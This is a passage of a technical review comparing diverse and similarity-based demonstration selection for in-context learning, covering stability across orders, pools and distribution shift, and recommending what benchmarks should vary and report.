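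Xiao and colleagues used a larger sample, testing ten orders for each combination of three models, nine datasets and two prompt lengths. The standard deviation across orders, averaged over the 54 combinations, was 0.52 points for nearest neighbours and 0.51 for TopK-Div. Adding diversity therefore made no visible difference to how much the score depended on order.

The same data allow a weaker test of stability across demonstration sets. Over ten random seeds, the standard deviation averaged 0.66 points for random selection and 0.60 for Div, which was slightly steadier. Both figures are small partly because each query has its own demonstrations, so good and bad choices average out across queries.

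Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning*, report a more favourable result. Their selector, Dual-Div, was robust to reordering on three biomedical tasks with Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It first picks a limited set of candidates S from the whole collection V by maximising

Σ_{i in V} max_{j in S} sim(i, j) + λ log det(W_S)

The first term rewards candidates that represent the collection well, and the second uses the determinant of their similarity matrix W_S to reward variety. A second stage ranks the candidates against the test queries.

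Wang and colleagues found that diversity in the first stage mattered more than the ranking in the second. The second stage scores each candidate separately, so it can choose demonstrations that repeat each other. The baselines also have two stages, but they start from random candidates or from candidates chosen only to represent the collection. Dual-Div's stability may therefore come from a better shortlist, and it does not show that varied demonstrations are more stable than a query's true nearest neighbours.

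### Sentiment under distribution shift

Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps when demonstrations and queries come from different distributions. In one test, they used SST-2 queries throughout and took the four demonstrations from SST-2, IMDB (another set of film reviews) or Amazon shopping reviews.

| Model | Demonstrations | Random | Nearest neighbours | Div | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
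| Llama-3.1-8B | SST-2 | 91.4% | 93.9% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IMDB | 88.9% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon | 88.3% | 89.5% | 86.6% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SST-2 | 93.2% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | IMDB | 88.7% | 89.9% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Amazon | 88.7% | 89.4% | 90.5% | 89.6% |

TopK-Div had a smaller shift loss than nearest neighbours in all four comparisons. With Llama and Amazon demonstrations, for example, it lost 2.8 points and nearest neighbours lost 4.4. But TopK-Div started 1.5 points behind with matching demonstrations, so after the shift it led by only 0.1 points, or one review in 1,000. Its only sizeable lead was 1.2 points, with Gemma and IMDB. Div was inconsistent across models, since with Amazon demonstrations it was the worst method for Llama and the best for Gemma.

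The effects were similarly small on other tasks. When demonstrations for CommonsenseQA came from school science questions, TopK-Div's lead over nearest neighbours grew from 0.4 to 1.0 points with Llama and from 0.5 to 0.6 with Gemma. For SCIQ queries with SQuAD demonstrations, its lead with Llama shrank from 0.8 to 0.2 points. On GeoQuery, TopK-Div's relative improvement over nearest neighbours grew under shift. This is weaker evidence than a wider gap in points, because a relative improvement also grows when the baseline falls and the gap stays the same.

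### Mathematics under distribution shift

The mathematics test used queries from PRM800K and took demonstrations from either PRM800K or GSM8K, which has easier school problems. The averages below cover two Llama and two Gemma models, each tested with four and with eight demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Random | Nearest neighbours | Div | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (matching) | 46.4% | 48.7% | 46.7% | 48.7% |
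| GSM8K | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.2% | 47.3% |

The June 2025 version of the paper prints much higher averages, such as 64.3% for Div with GSM8K demonstrations, because it divides the sum of eight scores by six.

Nearest neighbours and TopK-Div both lost about 1.4 points under the shift, so penalising redundancy did not reduce the loss. Div gained 1.5 points and random selection 1.2. Both choose demonstrations that are much less similar to the query, but similarity may matter less when even the closest school problem is a poor match.

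With GSM8K demonstrations, Div beat nearest neighbours in seven of the eight comparisons, and TopK-Div did so in four. Div's average lead of 0.9 points amounts to fewer than five of the 500 problems, and all eight comparisons use the same problems, so they are not independent evidence.

The shift sometimes helped. With four nearest neighbours as demonstrations, Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.2% when they came from PRM800K and 62.0% when they came from GSM8K, so its shift loss was negative. A pool that matches the queries in difficulty may have worse demonstrations in other respects, such as solutions that are harder to follow.

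In these tests, Div did slightly better than nearest neighbours when school problems served as demonstrations for harder ones, and TopK-Div's performance usually dropped less than that of nearest neighbours on the sentiment task. No single diverse method was more robust across both tasks.

### Variation between test subsets

Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, report figures that seem to count against diversity. Their method, CASE, looks for a few sets of demonstrations that work well for a whole task:

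1. Divide the training questions into five clusters, and build candidate sets with one example from each.
2. Predict each set's score from its examples' similarity to 20 validation questions, using a weighted sum.
3. Test one of the most promising sets on the language model, and update the weights.
4. Repeat until the ten best sets are clear enough.

CASE is a bandit method, named after the problem of finding the best slot machines without playing them all equally. It needed up to seven times fewer model calls than EXPLORA, an earlier method that also searches for good sets of demonstrations.

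To measure robustness, Purohit and colleagues divided each test set into ten parts and calculated the standard deviation of the scores across them. MMR had a larger standard deviation than nearest neighbours on all five datasets. The last column is an estimate of MMR's spread if only the test questions varied.

| Dataset | Test questions | Nearest neighbours | MMR | Expected from the questions alone |
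|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| AQuA | 254 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| TabMWP (questions about tables) | 7,686 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 1,147 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| StrategyQA | 490 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The estimate comes from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions in each part. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 54.4% with MMR, and each part has about 132 questions, so the formula gives 4.3 percentage points. The differences between the parts are about as large as they would be if every question had a fixed result and some parts contained harder questions.

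These figures are therefore weak evidence about sensitivity to the prompt, because the pool, the order and the selection rule stayed the same across parts. The largest gap, on AQuA, comes from parts of about 25 questions, where one answer changes the score by 4 points.

The same objection applies to CASE's advantage. It had the smallest standard deviation on four of the five datasets, and Purohit and colleagues conclude that its demonstrations are more robust. But CASE was also more accurate, at 79.9% on GSM8K, and scores closer to 100% vary less between random groups of questions. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 3.5 points for CASE on GSM8K, which is what Purohit and colleagues measured.

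### What a fair test would vary

A fair comparison of diverse and similar demonstrations would hold the model version, queries, encoder, number of demonstrations, prompt format and sampling settings fixed. It would also keep the total length similar, since some selectors may favour longer examples. The selectors would include random choice, nearest neighbours, and MMR with several values of λ. The following should vary, in the same way for every selector:

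- **The pool.** Testing the stability of nearest neighbours and MMR across sets requires several pools, such as random halves of a large collection.
- **The order.** Each set should appear in several random orders, and its score should be the average over them.
- **The source of the demonstrations.** One condition would draw them from the same dataset as the queries and another from a different one.
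- **The repetition.** Running an identical prompt more than once shows how many answers change through random sampling alone.

*TraceLLM* (2026), a study of linking software requirements to other documents, tested five random sets of demonstrations and ran each five times. Scores varied by 0.03 to 0.08, and some sets did worse than no demonstrations. Without the repeated runs, it would be unclear whether the variation came from the sets or from the model giving different answers each time.

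The number of pools also matters, because the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n values is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 35% for five values, 24% for ten and 10% for 50. Flip shares use the data better because every query contributes to them. A test with ten pools, five orders, two selectors and 1,000 queries needs 100,000 model calls, and more with repetition. That is expensive for the strongest models, but a test on fewer queries could still detect large differences.

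### What a benchmark should report

Many evaluations still fix one set of demonstrations in one order. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (November 2026), a study of whether one sentence follows from another, says it did not examine the order of demonstrations. It also reports that small changes in the prompt's wording had a measurable effect.

The order of the demonstrations alone can decide a close comparison between two models. If each model's score varies across orders with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the average in Li and colleagues' tests, the gap between the models has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Using the same order for both models does not remove this problem, because an order that suits one may not suit the other.

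A benchmark that uses demonstrations should publish the exact examples and their order, or the pool, selection rule, encoder and random seeds that produced them. It should state whether all queries share one set, who or what wrote the solutions, and whether anybody checked them. Alongside the main score, it should report the score without demonstrations and the spread over several sets and orders.

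The most useful addition to published results would be the model's answer to every question under every prompt. Other researchers could then calculate the flip share and the losses on the worst-affected questions, which they cannot work out from an average.
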